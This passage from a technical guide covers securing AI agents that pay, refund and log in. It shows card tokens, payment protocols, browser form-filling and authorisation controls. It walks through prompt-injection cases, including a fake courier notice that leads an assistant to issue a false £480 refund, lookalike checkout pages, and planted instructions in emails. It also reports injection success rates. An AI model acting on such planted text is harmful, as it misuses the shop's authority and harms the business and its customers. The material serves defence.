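A business can also issue its own single-use cards. With Stripe's *Issuing for agents*, the business can restrict each card to certain types of seller and have its own software approve or decline every charge. If the software doesn't reply within two seconds, Stripe applies the card's default rules. The shop's software could check the seller and amount against the order that Mia approved, without involving the model.

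The final charge can still exceed the amount the software approved. In Stripe's example, a seller gets approval for $75 and then takes $92, and the business has to dispute the extra $17 within 110 days. Ordinary code can compare the approved and charged amounts after every purchase, which is more reliable than waiting for someone to notice.

### Tokens from Visa and Mastercard

Visa and Mastercard issue their own substitutes for card numbers, called network tokens. Shops already use them for saved cards. The shop sends the token through the card network, which translates it into the real number for the bank.

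The networks have adapted these tokens for agents. American Banker's *Stripe advances security for agentic commerce* reports that Stripe can obtain one from Visa or Mastercard when a customer authorises an agent to shop, with limits based on the customer's request. The business running the agent stores the token once and can use it at any seller that accepts agent payments. Shared Payment Tokens can now use these network tokens, so the token a seller receives for one purchase may depend on a longer-lasting one from the network.

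| | Shared Payment Token | Agent network token | Single-use card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where it works | One seller that accepts it | Sellers that accept agent payments | Any online seller that accepts the card |
| What a thief needs | The token and the seller's Stripe access | The token and whatever proof the network requires | The card details, before the agent uses them |
| Main limit | Seller, amount and time | The customer's instructions | One purchase, with an approved amount |
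| Does it have to appear in a web form? | No | No | Usually |

Mastercard opposes single-use card numbers for agents. On its third-quarter 2026 earnings call, it called them a bridge that payment processors have chosen and said it would support only full tokenisation, according to The Paypers' *Mastercard and OpenAI sign agentic commerce partnership*. This position has a good security argument behind it, because anyone who sees an unused single-use card number can try to use it. Mastercard also has a commercial reason, since it sees room to charge for new uses of its tokens.

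A Shared Payment Token is the better choice for the shop if the seller accepts one. If the seller has only a card form, a single-use card for $60 is far safer than the shop's real card.

### Agent payment protocols in late 2026

Sellers and agents also need a shared way to describe a basket, confirm the total and pass on the payment. Three protocols provide this, and each handles the card differently.

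| Protocol | What the seller gets | Where the card details are |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP), through Stripe | A Shared Payment Token | The payment form and Stripe; possibly the agent's servers |
| Universal Commerce Protocol, card payment through Stripe | A Shared Payment Token tied to one checkout | The agent's server, then Stripe |
| Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) | Payment data with a signed record of the buyer's permission | A separate "credentials provider", such as a digital wallet |

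OpenAI built ACP into ChatGPT's Instant Checkout, according to Basis Theory. UCP supports Apple Pay and Google Pay as well as cards. With Stripe's card method for UCP, the token's maximum amount should match the checkout total. The token expires after an hour unless the agent's server sets a different expiry time.

AP2, which Google developed, is mainly meant to prove what the buyer agreed to. Version 0.2 added purchases with no human present, such as buying scarce tickets the moment they go on sale, according to The Paypers' *Google donates the Agent Payments Protocol to FIDO Alliance*. The buyer gives instructions in advance. A related standard from Mastercard and Google, Verifiable Intent, links the buyer's identity, instructions and the agent's actions in a record that is hard to alter. In a dispute, the seller and the bank can each see only the parts they need, according to The Paypers'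 *Mastercard and Google launch Verifiable Intent*.

This record would help Mia show that she approved $60, not $75. It doesn't keep the card number secret, so a developer who adopts AP2 still has to check where the card details go.

The protocols haven't settled into one standard:

- In April 2026, the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that sets login standards, took over AP2 and Verifiable Intent. Members from Mastercard and Visa chair the group that is developing them, according to Help Net Security's *FIDO Alliance wants to keep AI agents from going rogue* (2026).
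- In September, Visa, Mastercard and Ant International began work on a shared way to identify agents, as The Straits Times' *Payment firms Visa, Mastercard and Ant International team up* reported.
- In October, EMVCo, which maintains technical standards for cards, was developing a way for sellers and banks to see what a consumer had authorised, according to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026).
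- That month, Sierra, Meta, Shopify, Stripe and Walmart also announced the Personal Agent Protocol. Stripe and Shopify already belonged to a rival protocol run by Visa, as Dina (2026), in *Sierra announces Personal Agent Protocol, an open standard for personal AI agents*, pointed out.

Visa is trying to make the choice of protocol matter less. It says its Intelligent Commerce Connect, which began as a pilot with selected partners, lets a seller use one connection to accept payments through ACP, UCP and two other protocols.

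Few people are using any of this yet. At the end of October, Hobart-Williams reported in *Visa targets more agentic commerce amid thin transactions* (2026) that purchases by agents remained limited, although those between businesses showed promise. Mastercard's chief executive also called the numbers insignificant overall but said they were growing every week. Banks seem more prepared than their customers. By April, 99% of those that issue Mastercard cards could support tokens for agents, according to *Strategic talk with Mastercard at MPE 2026* (Vorniceanu, 2026), a summary of an interview with a Mastercard executive. Mastercard expected broad adoption to take another two or three years.

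The shop can prepare for changes by keeping the protocol inside `buy_part`. A developer could then replace the payment code without changing what the model sees, and the model would still choose a seller, a part and a card name.

### Browser agents on checkout and login pages

Some purchases will still happen on ordinary web pages. A browser agent reads the page, clicks and types. The harness usually gives the model screenshots, text from the page, or both. If the model types the card number itself, the number has to be in its context and also appears in its tool call.

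A password manager or another program in the browser can fill in the form instead:

1. The model reads the page and finds fields labelled "Card number", "Expiry date" and "Security code".
2. It calls `fill_card("parts card")`.
3. The filling program gets the page's address from the browser and compares it with the address approved for this purchase.
4. If they match, the program fetches the card and puts the details into the fields.
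5. The tool returns "3 fields filled", and the model clicks the button to pay.

Logging in to the courier's website works the same way, with the password in place of the card. The model's context only has to indicate that a field needs a password and which saved login to use.

#### What the model can see afterwards

After the program fills in the form, the next screenshot may show the card number, because websites normally display it in full instead of hiding it behind dots like a password. The text version of the page can also include the contents of a field. If the model has a tool for running scripts in the page, it can often read even a password hidden behind dots.

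Many checkouts put the card fields in a frame, a small page from the payment company inside the seller's page. Browsers stop the seller's scripts from reading the frame, but software that controls the browser can often access its contents. Stripe's instructions for one payment method tell agents to search every Stripe frame on the page.

The harness can stop taking screenshots and reading the page from when the program fills in the card until the confirmation page loads. If the bank declines the card, the form may reappear with the number still in it, so the program should clear the fields before the harness captures the page again. The program can also search the page text for the exact number and remove it, as Ghosh's proxy does with replies. Covering the card field in screenshots is less reliable because the page may also display the number elsewhere.

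A confirmation page usually shows only the last four digits of the card, but it may also contain the buyer's address and a link that opens the order without a login. That link is a bearer credential, like a signed URL. If the assistant creates a new key on the courier's account page, the page will probably display the whole key, and the next screenshot will put it in the context. A person or an ordinary program should create the key instead.

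Logging in also creates a session cookie, a value the browser sends with later requests to show that the user has signed in. Anyone who copies the cookie may be able to use the account without the password. A tool that exports cookies, or shows the model the browser's request headers, can therefore undo the password manager's protection.

#### Lookalike sites

The model shouldn't decide whether a site is genuine, because the models that Ahmed and colleagues tested did poorly with fraudulent sites. A form-filling program checks only the site's address, so a convincing logo doesn't affect it. AI Engineer (2026) similarly says in a talk summary that recognising a page doesn't establish who the merchant is.

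This check works better for passwords than for cards. A password belongs to one site, and the password manager can save that site's address when the user creates the account. A card works at millions of sites, so the program has no single address to check against. The shop could keep a list of regular suppliers and have Mia approve any new one.

The program has to check the address of the whole page as well as the address of the card frame. A fraudulent shop can open an account with a payment company and put that company's genuine form on its own page.

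Link's approval screen can help, but how much depends on who supplies its information. For a single-use card, the agent supplies the seller's name and web address, and an explanation of at least 100 characters for the customer to read. If a lookalike site has misled the agent, it could give the real seller's name with the wrong address. For a Shared Payment Token, Link works out the seller's identity itself, which gives the customer much better evidence.

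#### Tokens in the checkout page

Stripe also lets browser agents pay without the card number. Some of its checkout pages contain a block that people can't see, with a field for a Link Pay Token. The agent reads the seller's account identifier from this block and asks the customer to approve a payment to that account. Link returns a token that lasts up to 30 minutes, and the agent puts the token in the field. The card form then changes to show a saved card, and the agent submits the payment.

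In Stripe's sample command, the agent prints this token, so the model can read it. That matters less than printing a card number would, because the agent requests the token for one seller's account. Still, a program could pass the token to the page without showing it to the model.

A fraudulent page could include a copy of the hidden block with the attacker's account identifier. Link identifies the seller from that account, so the approval screen should show the attacker's business name. The customer would then have to notice that it wasn't the seller she expected.

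WebMCP, a proposed way for websites to offer tools directly to browser agents, could replace some of this searching and typing. According to Stripe's *Agentic commerce*, agents can already use it to complete payments in Stripe's forms. Storekit, which makes ordering pages for restaurants, points out that WebMCP isn't yet a standard browser feature.

#### One-time codes and handing over to a person

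Before approving an online payment, a bank may ask for an extra check called 3D Secure, such as a code sent to the cardholder's phone or a confirmation in the bank's app. The shop's assistant can have a tool enter a login code for a routine supplier account, as described earlier, but the bank's check is meant to confirm that the cardholder approves the payment. If software reads and enters the bank's code automatically, the bank learns only that the software can read her messages.

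Link sends the customer to a separate page for this check, and the purchase continues by itself when she finishes. If she doesn't complete it, the agent has to make a new request.

An agent can also hand the whole payment over to the user. storekit's WebMCP tools let an agent fill a basket, but they don't include payment or discount codes, so the customer reviews the order and pays on the page. This adds perhaps half a minute to a restaurant order. It also suits the shop's occasional purchases, though it would be tiresome if the assistant bought forty small parts a day.

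When Mia takes over to enter her card details, the harness should stop taking screenshots and reading the page before she types anything. It should start again only after the card form has gone, because otherwise the first new screenshot could contain everything she typed. An "I've finished" button isn't enough by itself, since she may press it while the card number is still on the screen.

#### Testing a checkout

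A developer can check all of this without risking a real card. Link has a test mode that supplies the card number 4000009990001984 and never charges the customer's account. The developer can run the agent on a practice checkout page, then search the model's inputs, its tool calls and the logs for that number. The search should also cover the number with a space after every fourth digit, because many forms display it that way.

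Somebody also has to check the screenshots, either by eye or with text recognition. The test should include a declined payment, a page that reloads halfway through and a handover to a person, because the card number is most likely to reappear at those points. A second run on a page with the wrong address should end with the fields still empty. The developer needs one successful purchase as a positive control.

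## What a model can still do with a credential it cannot see

A man signed in to account 311 has bought a £12 mug and a £480 coffee machine from the shop. The mug arrived broken, and he asks the assistant for his money back. Below his complaint he pastes what looks like a notice from the courier. According to the notice, order 4652, the coffee machine, came back undelivered and the shop owes him a full refund, but the machine is actually in his kitchen.

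The model treats the notice as genuine and calls `refund_payment` with order 4652 and £480. The tool confirms that the order belongs to account 311, adds the payment company's access token, and sends the request. The payment company returns £480 to the man's card. The token never entered the model's context, so a filter scanning for secrets would have found nothing.

Possessing a secret is different from having the authority to use it. A thief with the token can send requests from any computer until the token expires. The model doesn't have the token, but it has authority over refunds because the shop's software acts on its tool calls. Server-side tools, placeholders and references keep the token from the model but leave that authority in place.

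### The confused deputy

Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes the same failure in a program unrelated to AI. Customers of Tymshare, which rented out computer time, used a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the computer can run. They could name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also recorded statistics in a system directory, so Tymshare had given it permission to write there. The billing records were in the same directory. One customer named the billing file as the destination for his debugging output, and the compiler overwrote the records.

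The customer neither had nor stole permission to change that file. He supplied its name, and the compiler used permission it already had, much as the tool used the access token when the man with the coffee machine supplied an order number. Hardy attributes the problem to the compiler having "authority stemming from two sources", the customer and Tymshare, with no way to specify which it was using for each file.

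Hardy's solution was the capability, a reference that identifies a file and also carries permission to use it. A customer would give the compiler a capability for his own output file, but he couldn't give it one for the billing file because he wouldn't have one. Checking file names wouldn't have solved the problem, because some customers had good reasons to write to the system directory, and a list of forbidden files would need updating whenever somebody added another file that needed protection.

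Hardy's compiler treated a file name only as a file name, but a model can find instructions anywhere in its context, including in a pasted notice. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) therefore treats prompt injection as a way to bypass authorisation. It argues that developers should ask both whether they can block untrusted content and what authority that content can cause an agent to exercise.

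Definitions of the confused deputy vary. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) defines it as a case where the agent is allowed to use a resource but the user who started the task is not. For example, an employee asks for everyone's salaries and gets them because the agent can read the personnel database. This definition covers the man in account 311, who can't issue refunds himself. It doesn't apply when Mia asks the assistant to work through the inbox and a stranger's email leads it to refund the wrong order, because Mia is allowed to issue refunds. *Delegation Without Trust* (Dantuluri and Sundi, 2026) defines the confused deputy more broadly, as planted content leading an agent to use its legitimate authority for an attacker's purpose, which covers both cases.

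### How much risk remains?

The eight threat scores from Kenney and colleagues show where a vault helps least. Each score is likelihood multiplied by impact, both rated from 1 to 5.

| Threat | Without the vault | With the vault |
|---|---|---|
| Secret pasted into a prompt | 25 | 4 |
| Indirect prompt injection | 25 | 12 |
| Credential sent to the wrong site | 20 | 4 |
| Credential found in the sandbox | 20 | 4 |
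| Connection with excessive permissions | 20 | 15 |
| Reuse of a long-lived credential | 20 | 8 |
| Leak through logs or error messages | 16 | 8 |
| Misconfigured connection | 9 | 6 |

Excessive permissions and indirect prompt injection, in which instructions are planted in emails and web pages, have the highest remaining scores. This makes sense because a vault doesn't change what the model decides or what the credential permits.

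The scores are ordinal judgments, which rank the threats but don't measure the distance between them. A fall from 25 to 12 therefore doesn't mean that the vault halves the risk of prompt injection. On this scale, 12 can only be 3 times 4, so Kenney and colleagues must have lowered both the likelihood and the impact. It isn't obvious why a vault would make an injection less likely. They also name prompt injection as one of the two threats that improved least, although its score fell further than the scores of four other threats.

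A proper measurement would run the same attacks on the same agent twice, once with its secrets visible and once with them hidden. No published benchmark seems to have made this comparison. CredLeakBench doesn't, because Ahmed and colleagues let the agent see the account details. Kenney and colleagues say that running an existing prompt-injection benchmark against a vault would be the most valuable extension of their work.

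The nearest figures come from *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026), which summarises tests of 27 models. Each planted instruction presented a forbidden action as a necessary step in the user's task. On average, 12 cheaper models attempted the action in 60.3% of trials and 15 flagship models in 18.9%. GPT-4o mini attempted it in every trial, and a preview of Gemini 3.1 Pro in none. The figures count attempts because the test software prevented any real harm. Some trials counted the disclosure of a planted marker instead of a forbidden tool call.

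The wording of the attack also mattered. Mistral Large attempted the forbidden action in 2.7% of trials when the instruction was crude and in 45.9% when it looked like part of the task. The false courier notice also looks like part of the task.

An attacker is also more likely to succeed with repeated attempts. In May 2026, Anthropic reported that attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt, but 5–6% of the time when the attacker could adapt over 100 attempts. A customer who fails to get a refund can reword his message and try again.

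### What an authorised call can reach

A tool call can be properly authorised and still bring private data into the context. Suppose the shop adds a tool that lets the assistant search its email for earlier correspondence about an order. A search for "refund" might return emails from a dozen other customers, with their addresses and phone numbers. If one of those emails contains a planted instruction, the model could copy the others into its reply, even though the email password never left the vault.

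*Whispers of Wealth* (2026) reports a test of this kind on an agent that used Google's Agent Payments Protocol. In the messages, the attacker claimed to be a different user. The agent retrieved the other user's data in two of ten trials and partly attempted to in three more. Ten trials are too few for a reliable rate, but they show that the agent could take a user's identity from the conversation. Like `get_order`, the shop's email search should take the customer's identity from her session. It should search only her messages and return only the passages that mention the order.

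Approving a host can also allow too much, as with the courier's page that lists API keys. Anthropic learned from a data leak that approving a domain gives an agent every function reachable there. The payment company's address may accept requests not only for refunds but also to export the customer list or change the bank account that receives the shop's takings.

### Does a vault only move the target?

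Keeping secrets away from agents usually means storing many secrets in one place, such as the LiteLLM gateway in Hartman's example. On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM on PyPI, where Python programmers download software. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the code was designed to collect environment variables, SSH keys, cloud credentials and database passwords, and send them to an address that resembled LiteLLM's own. The company believes the attackers got in through Trivy, a security scanner it used when preparing releases. The FBI's *Cyber Criminal Group TeamPCP* (2026) names the group responsible and warns that criminals may use the stolen credentials long after the theft.

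LiteLLM says the packages were available for about 40 minutes. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours 32 minutes from upload to quarantine, and more than 119,000 downloads. Anyone deciding whether to replace their keys should use PyPI's longer period. LiteLLM's advice is more cautious, and covers anyone who installed the package during a window of more than five hours.

Hartman writes that the campaign took over 300 GB of compressed credentials and affected about 500,000 "corporate identities". PyPI, LiteLLM and the FBI give no such totals. Comparitech's *LiteLLM supply chain attack compromises thousands* gives the same figure of about 500,000 for stolen credentials, so Hartman's "corporate identities" may be credentials, and one company can lose hundreds of those.

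Later figures for the organisations involved are much lower. eSecurity Planet's *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* describes a 153 GB archive of 433,909 files. The security firm Hudson Rock tied part of the archive to 2,488 business domains. CloudSEK's *FBI FLASH-20260702-01 Explained* (2026) counts more than 2,500 potentially exposed organisations and warns that exposure does not mean confirmed compromise. It also counts about 434,000 exposed build pipelines, the automated systems that test and release software. That appears to be the number of files, since The Hacker News' *Malicious LiteLLM Releases Tied to Trivy Hack May Have Exposed 2,100+ Organizations* (2026) says CloudSEK built its dataset from roughly 434,000 files. A few thousand organisations is therefore a better-supported estimate than half a million, though how many lost a working key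 is unknown.

The malicious code in the March attack took secrets from any computer that installed it, not from a central vault. It did this whether or not the computer ran the gateway. The gateway's official Docker image was not affected because it specified exact versions of the software it installed.

An attack in April better illustrates the danger of keeping many keys together. *CVE-2026-42208* (Clark, 2026), a report from the security firm Sysdig, describes a flaw that let strangers query the gateway's database without logging in. The gateway had put text from incoming requests straight into its SQL, the mistake that the parameterised query in `get_order` avoids. The first attempt to exploit the flaw came 36 hours after a public vulnerability database listed it, and the attacker went directly to the three tables that held keys and settings. Clark saw no sign that anyone later used a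 stolen key. The US government added the flaw to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities on 8 May, according to CIRCL's *CVE-2026-42208 (GCVE-0-2026-42208)* (2026).

So the objection that a vault only moves the target has some merit. Whether the move is worthwhile depends on how easy each place is to attack. In an example with invented numbers, ten agents hold one key each, and each has a 5% chance of leaking it in a year. The expected loss is 10 × 0.05 = 0.5 keys a year. A vault holding all ten keys, with a 1% chance of a break-in each year, has an expected loss of 0.01 × 10 = 0.1 keys. The number of keys multiplies both sides equally, so the vault has the lower expected loss whenever it is less likely to be broken into than an agent is to leak its key. But a break-in exposes all the keys at once, and the shop might have to stop refunds, bookings and invoices on the same day while it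 replaced them.

I agree with the usual reply to the objection, that a small program with fixed behaviour is easier to defend than a model that reads untrusted text. Dantuluri and Sundi wrote a working authorisation broker in about 160 lines of Python, which a programmer could read in an afternoon. It accepted none of 200,000 forged tokens. A model takes any text as input, and nobody can list everything that might manipulate it. Programmers also know how to fix a flaw like the one in LiteLLM's gateway, while no comparable update ends prompt injection. Dholakia and Jaffer, in *Security Update*, tell users that LiteLLM versions 1.83.7 and later contain the fix.

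The reply works less well for LiteLLM itself, which also manages spending budgets, has an administration website and connects to dozens of providers. Each feature gives an attacker something else to try, so a broker should do as little as possible. The shop should also be wary of writing its own, because Anthropic found that the established isolation software it used held up, while a proxy it had built failed.

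The shop can keep the payment company's token in a different store from the courier's key, so that one break-in doesn't expose both. It can also specify exact software versions and wait before installing new ones. The FBI suggests setting a minimum age, such as seven days. Security fixes should be an exception, because the first attempted attack on the gateway came within a week of LiteLLM's own announcement of the flaw.

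### Limiting what the assistant may do

None of this protects the £480. To protect it, the shop has to limit the assistant's authority, which agent frameworks mostly leave to the developer. Mellafe Zuvic examined the public code of LangChain and LangGraph, LlamaIndex and Stripe's Agent Toolkit. All of them let a developer choose which tools a model has, but by default none checks whether the values in a call are allowed before the tool runs. A model given a refund tool in such a framework can therefore choose the order and the amount, unless the tool's own code restricts them.

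#### Separate credentials for reading and writing

Most of the assistant's conversations are about where a parcel is. The shop can run these with read-only credentials and keep the token that authorizes refunds in a separate service. An instruction planted in a delivery note then can't cause a refund during an order lookup, because nothing in that session can issue one. Anthropic similarly says that an agent with read-only database access is suitable for far wider use than one that can change live data.

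This wouldn't have stopped the coffee machine refund, because the man had asked for a refund and the assistant needed the service that sends them. The shop also has to store and replace a second credential, and write some code to pass requests from one service to the other. The lookup session should pass on only an order number, because forwarding the whole conversation would include the planted text.

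#### Access for one user and one order

If the refund tool works only on orders belonging to the signed-in customer, nobody can use the assistant to refund a stranger's order. Staff can have their own limits too, so that a new employee can't use the assistant to send refunds that only Mia may approve. The drawback is that everyone has to sign in, and staff may each need an account with the payment company.

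The man's order was his own, so it would pass this check as well. The shop can set a tighter limit by using Hardy's capabilities. The customer opens his list of orders and clicks "Ask for a refund" beside the mug. The shop's server then gives the session a reference that works only for that order and for no more than £12. The notice about order 4652 can still mislead the model, but the model has no reference that would let it refund the coffee machine. This is slightly less convenient for customers, because someone with three broken items has to click three times.

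Dantuluri and Sundi, whose company sells a related product, tested this kind of limit on agents that pass work to other agents. In 2,000 simulated cases, a hijacked agent with a general credential could take all 8,100 actions in the system. With a credential made for its task, it could take an average of 1.5. That average depends on how small the simulated tasks were, and they put more weight on the finding that it doesn't grow with the system.

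They also report that their broker blocks confused-deputy attacks, but it can do so only when the attacker wants something outside the task. If the man clicks on the coffee machine himself and lies about it, he gets a valid reference for a £480 refund.

#### Fixed rules for each request

To catch the lie, the shop needs rules that ordinary code applies to every refund, however convincing the conversation was.

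| What the rule covers | What the code requires | What it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Method and path | A request to create a refund, and no other kind | A change to the shop's bank details |
| Recipient | The card that paid for the order | A refund to a stranger's card |
| Amount | A positive number, no higher than the price or £50 | The £480 refund |
| Repetition | A unique label for each refund | The same refund sent twice |
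| Delivery | For missing parcels, confirmation from the courier's own system | Any refund based on the false notice |

The delivery rule works only if the tool gets the delivery status directly from the courier. If the model fills in an argument called `reason` with "undelivered", the only evidence for the false notice's claim is the notice itself. Mellafe Zuvic requires that no part of the rules come from a model, even indirectly.

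Mellafe Zuvic built a checker along these lines, called ScopeGate, which refuses anything the rules don't expressly allow. It blocked all 48 prepared attacks, and all 29 forbidden requests from a model that read each refusal before trying again. An earlier version let through an amount of "NaN", a special value meaning "not a number", because it checked whether the amount was above the limit, and that comparison is always false for NaN. ScopeGate now requires a real number within the permitted range.

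*Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) tested two checks outside the model, using four models and three ways of delivering the attack. With both checks on, no attack succeeded in 150 trials of each combination, and 99.3–100% of legitimate actions still went through. But an action the checks didn't cover reached its tool in 38% of trials with one small model and in every trial with another. The shop's rules should therefore refuse any type of request that nobody anticipated.

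Running the rules takes very little time, about 2.6 microseconds per decision in Dantuluri and Sundi's broker. Writing them and dealing with the honest customers they turn away takes more effort. The rules also can't settle every claim. If the man says the coffee machine arrived broken, the courier's record won't help, and someone has to look at a photo or ask for the machine back. The shop needs a monthly limit for each customer too, since ten false claims of £48 would also cost it £480.

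#### Approval by a person

Refunds are hard to reverse, so the shop can send those above £50 to Mia. She would probably stop the £480 refund if her screen showed the courier's delivery record, but she might well approve it if she saw only the model's summary, which would repeat the false notice. So the tool should fill in the order, amount and delivery status from the shop's and courier's systems.

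Approval gets less reliable as requests increase. Anthropic found that Claude Code users approved about 93% of permission prompts and paid less attention the more prompts they saw. The high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, since most of the requests may have been harmless. But if Mia has to approve forty refunds a day and nearly all are fine, she is likely to stop reading them properly. The £50 threshold might reduce that to three or four a day.

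Hartman suggests limiting how many requests an agent can send, and occasionally presenting a harmless request as a suspicious one to check that the approver is paying attention. In his design, a request fails if nobody answers within five minutes by default. The shop would need a longer limit, because a customer who writes at midnight would otherwise have to ask again in the morning.

#### Logs that record the reference

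After a planted instruction has misled an agent, Anthropic warns, the log shows only a successful, authorised request. The payment company's record of the £480 refund would look like any other. To investigate, the shop needs its own record of each refund:

- the customer's account and the session
- the reference that the model used, and the order or card it pointed to
- the message or tool result that the model had just read
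- the result of each rule, and the name of anyone who approved the refund

A name such as `card_1` expires with the conversation, so the log should also record the stored card's permanent vault identifier, but never the full card number.

A log lets the shop search for the wording of the courier notice, find other customers who used it, and ask for the money back, though it doesn't stop the first false refund. The messages contain private data, so the shop has to delete old entries and restrict who can read the log. Hartman would keep the log on a separate system where the broker can't alter past entries, and would have the broker stop issuing credentials whenever the log is unavailable. A fault in the log would then stop every refund until somebody repaired it. For a small shop, a few delayed refunds are probably better than a gap in the record.
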